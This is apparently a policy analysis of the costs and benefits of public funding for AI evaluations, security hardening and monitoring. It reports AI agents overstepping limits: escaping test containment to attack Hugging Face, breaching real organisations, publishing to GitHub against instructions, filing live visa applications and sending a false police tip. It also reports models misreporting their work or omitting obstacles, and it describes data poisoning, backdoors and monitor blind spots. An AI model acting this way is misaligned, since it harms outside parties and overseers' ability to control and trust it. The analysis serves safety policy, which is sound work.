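
Some tests were flawed from the start, making agents look more or less capable than they were. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark. On two other benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs and could cause agents to fail tasks they were able to do.

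Making tests cheaper can weaken them for safety purposes. Ndzomga found that testers who kept only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70% could drop 44–70% of the tasks and still rank agents in nearly the same order. A company choosing between two coding agents may need only that ranking, but a safety tester needs to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous level, and the shortened tests were much worse at predicting scores. They explained at best 90% of the variation between agents, and only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The filter also discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, where a new danger would be likely to appear first.

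### When a result changes a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of internal test results. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported. These problems reflected a trade-off between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

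The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release because of a test, but it only weakly supports public funding, because OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. It also followed a summer of security incidents that had put the company under unusual scrutiny, so the company may be less likely to act on a bad result in a quieter year. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a cancelled release than about a bad result that a company accepted.

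It is less clear how much of the loss the decision removed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In extracts published by thezvi, OpenAI describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 off the market and may have led to a better model, but it didn't end the problem.

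More often, a company responds to a test by changing its safeguards and releasing the model anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. After concluding that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored everything it did. OpenAI also began to require an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use such a model.

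Most of these responses are security hardening or monitoring. A funder who credits their whole effect to the evaluation will overstate what testing achieves alone. Funders should include the cost of the response when judging whether the test was worth it.

Evaluation results also have to arrive in time to be useful, whoever employs the testers. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes two early tests by the American government's institute. In November 2024 the institute reported that publicly known methods could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after the full model's release. Because this was a pre-deployment test, OpenAI may well have seen the findings earlier, but customers and other developers could not use the published report before the release.

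### Harm from testing

Testing can also increase the expected loss. A model that passes because it recognised the test may be released more widely than an untested one. An agent can also do real damage during the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for cyber skills escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

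On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

A funder should subtract this kind of harm from the benefit of testing. If the programme worth $250 million a year has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $500 million intrusion, the expected harm is $50 million a year and the net benefit falls to $200 million. Accidents can also interrupt testing. After another OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training in September, the company suspended both evaluations and training of its most capable models, according to Mint. Bloomberg reported in November that training had resumed only after OpenAI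 cut off the models' internet access.

A safer test facility would run agents on machines with no route to the internet and give them copies of the websites and software they need. Neither DSIT's spending plan nor the October 2026 Budget package gives a separate sum for such a facility. In the example above, a facility that eliminated the risk of intrusion would be worth up to $50 million a year, and one that halved it would be worth up to $25 million. A model may find it easier to recognise an artificial internet as a test, so some of the money might have to go on making the copies realistic.

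### Company tests and shared methods

Testing one company's model mainly reduces the risk from that model. A shared method, such as a set of tasks, grading rules or software for running tests, can help every developer. If designing a test costs $2 million and running it costs $50,000, ten developers working separately would spend $20.5 million, compared with $2.5 million if they shared one design.

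A shared method can also cover more of the risk. If one company accounts for a fifth of the loss from testable faults, testing only its model would reduce the $20 billion hazard by 0.25%, which is worth $50 million a year. If every developer used the test and acted on it equally often, the reduction would be 1.25%, or $250 million a year.

AISI's Inspect is a software framework for building and running evaluations. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, uses Inspect to run its tests and record their costs. This shows that others find the software useful, but because AstaBench isn't a safety test, it provides little evidence of how much risk Inspect removes.

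Evaluators could also save money by sharing results. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists pay separately for much the same runs, then publish only a single score, which nobody can build on. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it hosts a project that collects results in a common format, but the duplication it describes is wasteful. Evaluators can share less about dangerous skills because of the need for secrecy.

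Public tests also become less reliable over time, because developers can train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving the underlying skill. In one analysis described by Hugging Face, 7 of 17 benchmarks had no held-back tasks, and another 5 did not hold back the right kind. A public funder could publish the software and grading method while keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly. That would require continuing funding rather than a one-off grant. It would also require independent checks, since a flaw in a test that everyone uses can hide the same fault in every company's model.

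Companies have less reason to pay for research into what models can do than for tests of their own products. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that such research is costly and brings little immediate commercial return. It proposes a fellowship for researchers in AI evaluation and security, including a budget for fast grants, at about $40 million a year. Before committing to the full programme, the government could run a pilot for $5–10 million to see whether the grants produce tests that developers use.

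## What security hardening costs and how long it protects

Security hardening is meant to reduce losses that begin with a badly guarded server or an engineer who has sold his password. The evaluation formula left these losses out because testing a model can't reveal such weaknesses. The basic security measures are familiar from other industries and put little burden on a company. Protection from the best-equipped spies would take years to build and would slow research. It might also keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it for only a few months, until somebody gives away an equally capable model.

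### Theft, tampering and outages

Security engineers have three aims. *Confidentiality* means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, *integrity* means keeping data and systems free of tampering, and *availability* means keeping them running. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example of an attack on each. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or setting triggers, breaches integrity. Someone who floods an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding attacks availability.

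Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives already lead companies to protect availability, because an outage immediately loses them revenue and customers. Confidentiality gets some attention, partly because of RAND's work on protecting model weights. They think integrity gets too little, and that nobody has yet described the threats to it and the defences in comparable detail.

*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, is less reassuring about availability. It describes a growing gap between how important AI data centres are to government and defence and how well they are protected against power cuts, physical attacks and cyberattacks. Both views may be right, because the company does not bear the losses of a hospital or an army that relied on the model. The market may therefore make models reliable enough for office work but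 not for an emergency.

The evidence on integrity is more worrying for a funder, because some attacks require no break-in. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model a way past its safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The leading models are probably much larger, so the result may not carry over, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size.

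Better server security would not have stopped either attack. Developers have to check the training data instead, but those checks are still weak. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Public funding for integrity would probably have to go to research first, because there is little finished technology to buy.

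### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
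|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
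| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes all the measures in the levels below it. A thief needs only one open route, so money spent on guards achieves little if a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine. The return on security spending is therefore uneven, because closing nine of ten routes may barely delay a patient attacker, while closing the last one may keep him out.

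The output limit at SL4 can still protect a model's weights after a break-in. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the machines that hold them. Copying the weights would then take about 230 days, even for an intruder who controls all the software. The same limit allows about 17,000 English words a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users.

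RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others expected them to fail and severely harm legitimate work. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A single probability for what SL5 would prevent would obscure that disagreement.

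### Progress since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Her estimate was an impression from dealing with the companies, none of which had published its level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the SL5 Task Force's first draft of what the top security level would require. Thiergart co-leads the task force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading developers. The standard is meant to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer would cut its research network off from all outside networks and keep the model weights in "weight enclaves" that are even more isolated. Each enclave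 would sit in a single building and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks.

The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft does not resolve some hard problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

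RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses devices that let data travel in only one direction. It doesn't cover training, and its users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted access to the building. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are very different from a developer's everyday work.

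Other recent work extends the scale or looks for gaps in it. In July, NIST, the American standards agency, issued a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the five levels to the methods and know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights because an important idea may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation, so limiting how fast data can leave the building doesn't keep it from leaking.

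### The price of the higher levels

There seems to be no public estimate of what it costs a developer to reach any level from SL1 to SL4. The main chapters of RAND's 2024 report describe the measures but don't price them, noting only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. The one rough figure for SL5 is in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which puts the cost of building full-scale facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo was the lead author of the RAND report, so this is an informed guess, but it has no breakdown.

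Nevo's figure also covers more than security. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that an AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, so a large data centre with ordinary security already costs tens of billions. A funder needs to know the extra cost of building it to SL5, which Nevo's figure doesn't give.

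Slower research could cost more than construction. Thiergart expects "prohibitive productivity costs" if developers divide up information as strictly as secret American programmes do. She also considers government clearances too slow for the industry, and points out that few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft SL5 standard might rule out training one model across several distant sites, because the enclaves at those sites could exchange large amounts of data only by disk.

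Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels of protection for research methods as ordinary good practice that adds little burden, and the third as probably achievable without changing a company beyond recognition. They say the top two might require restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to, and expect this to interfere with work more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are in people's heads.

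Even a small slowdown is expensive for a leading developer. If a company spends a hypothetical $10 billion a year on research and new rules make its staff 5% less productive, the rules cost it $500 million a year, five times the $100 million programme in the earlier examples. The developer would certainly count that as a loss, but it is less clear whether the public should, because slower work on a dangerous model may also give others time to prepare, unless a less careful competitor takes the lead.

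Some measures are probably much less disruptive. Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor even while the model is running. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, acknowledges that encryption adds some overhead, especially when the work comes in small pieces. The check that the system is genuine usually happens once at the start, so it doesn't delay individual requests. NVIDIA has an interest in describing the overhead as manageable, and the total slowdown will depend on how a developer uses the chips.

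A government can work up to a full-scale data centre in stages. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, and only then full-scale construction. He also wants intelligence agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, under controlled conditions, and to require quick repairs. These tests may be the most useful thing the public sector can provide, since commercial testers can't fully imitate a state's methods. New defences against states are likely to need several years of research, and FAS warns that companies can fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand.

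### From a prevented theft to a lower risk

The value of hardening depends on three quantities:

risk reduction = share of expected loss that runs through stolen or altered models × chance that hardening prevents the theft or alteration × share of the danger period before equivalent models are freely available

With invented numbers,

20% × 30% × 50% = 3%

At the illustrative hazard of $20 billion a year, a 3% reduction is worth $600 million a year, six times the cost of a $100 million programme. Both this 3% and the 1.25% reduction in the evaluation example come from made-up inputs, so the difference doesn't show that security should rank above evaluations.

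The first number covers only harm that requires a copied or corrupted model. It excludes a criminal misusing a chatbot through an ordinary account, because hardening the weights doesn't prevent that. Theft should be considered separately because a stolen copy is cheap to use and impossible to recall. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to run a model for a thousand tokens (pieces of words). By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already permanently leaked.

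The 30% in the middle is an average over very different attackers. It would be right if criminals and states each accounted for half the loss, and SL3 stopped criminals half of the time and states a tenth of the time. Moving to SL5 might raise the rate for states to 50%, which would bring the average to 50%. The total reduction would then rise from 3% to 5%, which would be worth another $400 million a year.

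Over five years, the extra benefit of moving from SL3 to SL5 is $2 billion, or about 4.5% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. If the move added more than roughly that to construction costs, it wouldn't be worthwhile, even without counting slower research. With a hazard ten times as large, the limit would be 45%. The case for SL5 therefore depends heavily on how bad the theft of a future model would be, whereas SL2 and SL3 could be worthwhile on much milder assumptions.

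The calculation leaves out harm caused by a developer's own agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against misaligned models to overlap substantially with defences against states, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

### Four months

Once an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can do the same harm as a closed one, an attacker no longer needs to steal the closed model's weights. Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

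The 50% in the example is based on the assumption that a stolen model would stay dangerous for eight months, twice as long as the lag. If it stayed dangerous longer, hardening would prevent a smaller share of the harm, because attackers would do the rest with a model downloaded for free.

| How long the model stays dangerous | Share covered by a four-month lag | Risk reduction | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
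| 8 months | 50% | 3% | $600m |
| 2 years | 17% | 1% | $200m |
| 4 years | 8% | 0.5% | $100m |

A $100 million programme only just breaks even at four years, and the table assumes that the theft would have happened on the first day. If a thief would have needed two months to get in, only two months would remain for hardening to protect.

Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* why this kind of protection tends to run out. In his framework, attackers acquire a capability once it is worth more to them than it costs. The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people seek the capability and the authorities have more of them to hold off, even if the rules stay the same. Controls such as export restrictions raise the cost and delay the capability's spread for a limited time, but they may not contain it permanently.

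Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Suppose the total cost of acquiring a capability falls at that rate, starting from $20 million today. An attacker who values the capability at $5 million will buy it in 16 months. A security control that doubles the starting cost to $40 million delays the attacker by another eight months, and a control that raises the starting cost tenfold adds a delay of about 27 months.

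Hardening is weaker than such a control in one respect, because it makes stealing a model more expensive but not building or downloading one. It has an advantage in enforcement, though. Sytsma recommends methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to watch increases, and hardening requires watching only a few developers, however many people try to steal models. His framework is deliberately simplified, and it explains how controls weaken but doesn't predict when any particular one will fail.

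The four-month figure may also understate how long security protects. It describes models in general, and open models may take longer to match a specific dangerous skill. Developers can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and someone who stole it during that time would have a longer lead over open models. Better security may also lengthen the lag itself, because competitors can train their models on a closed model's answers or use its stolen methods. If the lag grew from four months to eight, the reduction in the two-year case would double to 2%.

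Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software can help its developer and the software's makers repair them before attackers have a similar model. If the most urgent repairs take six months, a four-month delay covers two-thirds of the work. The same delay would help much less against a biological threat for which a country needs years to expand vaccine production.

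A four-month delay may matter little to a fraudster who can wait, but a great deal to a government at war. Thiergart adds that the risk of sabotage is a reason to keep states out even after they have caught up. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, she argues, progress could become so fast that a sabotaged developer might never recover its position. This argument depends on progress accelerating very rapidly, and it is more persuasive as a reason to prepare SL5 than as a reason to impose it on everyone now.

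Tampering doesn't fit the four-month limit at all. A bank that has installed a coding assistant with a backdoor isn't any safer when a clean open model appears, so the last number in the formula should be close to 100%. Suppose altered models account for 5 of the 20 percentage points of loss and stolen ones for 15. In the two-year case the reduction becomes

15% × 30% × 17% + 5% × 30% = 0.75% + 1.5% = 2.25%

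Tampering then causes a quarter of the loss, but preventing it provides two-thirds of the benefit. This is a stronger reason to spend on integrity than the lack of attention it gets. But 30% seems optimistic for today's immature defences. At 10%, the benefit from preventing tampering falls to 0.5% and the total benefit to 1.25%, so the benefit depends heavily on whether research can improve those defences.

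### Protecting the targets instead

The cyber-defence money in Britain's October 2026 package pays to protect hospitals, power stations and banks from AI-assisted attacks, rather than to harden AI developers. That protection doesn't lapse when open models catch up, though it needs upkeep as attackers' tools improve.

The drawback is that the money must cover many targets. A budget of $100 million would give five developers $20 million each, enough to pay for a good deal of expert work, but it would give 5,000 hospitals and utilities $20,000 each. Shared tools and software repairs can stretch the money further, because fixing one flaw may protect every organisation that uses the program.

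Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to build defences against the later stages of an attack. He would concentrate on what an attacker needs besides the model, since some of it may stay scarce after the model becomes common. This might include laboratory materials for a biological attack. A cyberattack may have no comparable physical bottleneck, in which case the main way to use the delay is to repair the target's software. A government can start repairing software in its own hospitals without any developer's permission, while hardening a private company's data centre requires the company's cooperation or a law.

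## What monitoring costs and what it catches

A model that passes its tests and is never stolen can still do harm if a customer misuses an ordinary account or an agent goes beyond its task. Monitoring is meant to catch such conduct in time to stop it. Much of its cost rises with use of the model. Harmful sessions are so rare that most alarms will probably be false, and checking them can cost more than the computing used to generate them.

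### From a log to a stopped session

A monitoring system first logs prompts, outputs and agents' actions. Automated tools flag signs of trouble, and human reviewers decide whether the trouble is real. Someone also needs the power to block an answer, suspend an account or shut down an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company connects these parts in its own research. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless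 they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under that last rule, staff stop by default when they are unsure. If they first needed proof of harm, most ambiguous cases would continue.

Bengio and colleagues note that human oversight is often impractical when decisions come too fast, as in a chatbot with millions of users. People also tend to trust AI systems too much, so a tired reviewer may dismiss an alarm without checking it if an automated investigator has labelled it harmless.

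### Fixed and growing costs

Designing detectors, building the log store and writing the rules for staff cost roughly the same for a thousand users as for a million. Computing, storage and review cost more as use grows, and the system interrupts more customers' harmless work.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The total cost is unknown. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't disclose what share of its computing it monitors, and a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring. At 20%, $100 million a year would pay for monitoring only $500 million worth of computing. If a government paid the running costs of developers' monitoring, its spending would grow as fast as the use of AI.

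*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. OpenAI's 20% covers a different kind of monitoring, so comparing it with the 23.7% doesn't show whether overhead fell between 2025 and 2026.

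*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides better evidence of progress. It compared four versions of the filters, and the version that was hardest to defeat was also the cheapest to run. That version uses a cheap detector on all traffic and more expensive classifiers as a second stage. Research of this kind has a fixed cost and reduces the growing cost of monitoring, and other developers can use the published method.

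### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

If one session in 100,000 on a service is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones will still raise mostly false alarms. Out of a million sessions, it would flag nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

If automated flagging costs one cent a session, it costs $10,000 for the million sessions. If a reviewer paid $80 an hour spends 15 minutes on each alarm, each review costs $20. Reviewing 1,009 alarms then costs about $20,200, about twice as much as the automated flagging. The total is about $3,350 for each harm caught.

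| Version of the example | Harms caught | False alarms | Total cost | Cost per harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 1,000 | $30,200 | $3,350 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | $12,200 | $1,350 |
| Harm ten times rarer | 0.9 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $33,350 |
| Catch rate 99%, false-alarm rate 0.2% | 9.9 | 2,000 | $50,200 | $5,070 |
| Second automated check added | 8.1 | 50 | $12,200 | $1,500 |

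The more sensitive detector in the fourth row costs $20,000 more than the original and catches only 0.9 more harms, so each extra harm caught costs about $22,000. Its average cost is much lower, at $5,070 per harm.

In the last row, a second automated check costs $1 an alarm and dismisses 95% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the real ones. This saves $18,000 and lets 0.9 more harms through. The check is worth using if a missed harm costs less than about $20,000 on average, as with petty fraud, but not if the harm is a recipe for anthrax. A company could reasonably use it for fraud alarms and send every anthrax alarm straight to a person.

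At a large enough scale, the original detector may be impractical. With 100 million sessions a day, it would raise about 100,900 alarms, and reviewing them would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

In 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. At $20 each, human review of the flagged transcripts would have cost $184 million, or $46 million per incident. Anthropic deliberately used broad criteria for flagging, so a routine monitor should flag a smaller share, but no routine monitor could rely on people to read as many transcripts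 as this search flagged.

### From an alarm to a lower risk

The value of monitoring can be written as

risk reduction = share of expected loss from conduct that leaves visible traces × chance of a flag × chance of a response in time

With invented numbers,

15% × 40% × 25% = 1.5%

At the illustrative hazard of $20 billion a year, this 1.5% is worth $300 million. Like the 1.25% for evaluations and the 3% for hardening, it is not a basis for ranking the three measures.

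The 15% covers only recorded conduct. It leaves out what a criminal does with an open model on his own computer, where the developer has no log.

A detector can flag only the sessions it monitors. The detector in the earlier example caught 90% of the harmful sessions it monitored, so if it monitors only 44% of all harmful sessions, the chance that a harmful session is flagged is 40%. Coverage was incomplete even at the leading companies. Until August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all training and use of models with tools, and concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of that month, reports that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

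Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the incidents it had found. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that review actions afterwards caught every incident except the one Anthropic considered most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. This was a fairly easy test, since the company already knew what it was looking for. Many monitors read models' written reasoning, but developers reported in 2026 that this reasoning is an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate record of why models act.

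The chance of a timely response, the last number, may be the cheapest to improve. Raising it from 25% to 50% would double the risk reduction to 3%, the same gain as raising the chance of a flag to 80%. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so if an alarm had come near the start, a response within an hour could have ended them early. One incident from January went unnoticed until August. Anthropic acknowledged in July that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the faulty internet settings sooner.

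### OpenAI's pause of internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff observed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI stopped the model because of them.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it published them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but competitors in a public contest to train a small language model had already seen the faster training method it described, and six later record entries cited it. The leak did little harm, but a quick response would have been too late if the model had published a working attack tool.

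OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

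This is good evidence that watching a model in use can lead a company to stop it. It doesn't show how often the monitor works, because OpenAI gave no catch rate or false-alarm count and judged the severity of the misses itself. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt users less, which could lower the catch rate. The new monitor could help only in the sessions it covered.

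### What one company's logs leave out

Public monitoring collects information that no single developer has. It includes incident reporting, threat warnings shared by companies and agencies, and the tracking of people or groups who misuse several companies' products. Each company sees only the activity on its own products.

Open models may run without any company monitoring them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm. If someone released such a worm, the evidence would be on the victims' machines. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents.

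Companies can also learn from one another's reports where to look for failures they have missed. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions, then a fourth, that had gone unnoticed for up to seven months.

Pooling reports helps most with rare failures. If ten developers each had five near misses a year, and one in 50 turned into an accident, each developer would wait ten years on average for its own accident. An authority that received all the reports would see 50 near misses a year, enough to notice if the same safeguard kept failing.

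Existing reporting laws don't provide this reliably. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government testers. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

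In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices with channels for reporting incidents and near misses. Their definition of an incident includes an agent breaking through its operator's controls without instructions to do so, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. In a recent example, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

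A company cannot report an incident until it detects it, though. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. A duty to report within days of discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties in general begin when a company knows of an incident, and that finding out is expensive.

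A company may also hesitate to write down what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed, because a regulator or plaintiff could use the report against it. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which give some legal protection to those who report early and candidly. Protection that is too broad could shield a company that ignored an obvious danger.

Processing reports is probably cheap compared with investigating them. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents, some from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. If an authority received 20,000 reports a year and spent two hours on each, it would need about 25 full-time staff, who would cost £2.5 million a year at £100,000 each. That is small compared with the £40 million for Britain's National Agentic Security Unit.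 Investigations take far longer. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows an initial eight weeks for four incidents, so an authority would have to choose carefully which incidents to investigate.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles. In the false-alarm example, reviewers read about 1,000 harmless sessions to find nine harmful ones, or roughly 110 for each one found. The cost-per-harm figures above do not include this loss of privacy.

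Public monitoring can intrude further on privacy, because it gives more people copies of sensitive records and may require companies to keep them longer. GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and investigators need logs to reconstruct what happened, but any stored conversation can leak. In one incident, according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

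How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends heavily on what the authority collects. A report about an agent that misbehaved in a company's own test may contain no customer data. Tracking misuse across companies is much more intrusive because it means linking the accounts of identifiable people, and a false match could cut someone off from several services at once. An authority could reduce the harm by accepting names only after a human reviewer has confirmed the misuse, and by deleting them after a fixed period.

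Heavy monitoring may also drive some users away. Bengio and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that people can run them on their own devices and keep sensitive data to themselves. Many who switch to open models for that reason will be harmless, but anyone with something to hide can switch too, and then no developer can monitor what they do.

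## How much safety companies would buy without public money

Public money for a safety measure lowers risk only if companies would not have bought it themselves. Companies would buy quite a lot of safety on their own, because a developer loses customers when its product fails and loses its lead when a thief copies its model. But they would probably buy much less than the public would want. Much of the harm from an AI accident falls on other people, some harms are larger than any company could pay for, and competitors can copy what a company learns.

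### Why companies buy safety at all

AI companies have commercial and legal reasons to buy some safety without public money. A bank will not keep paying for an assistant that tells people the wrong balance, and other banks that hear of the mistake may never sign up. An AI company may also be liable, meaning a court can make it compensate people it has harmed. It also has secrets to protect, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

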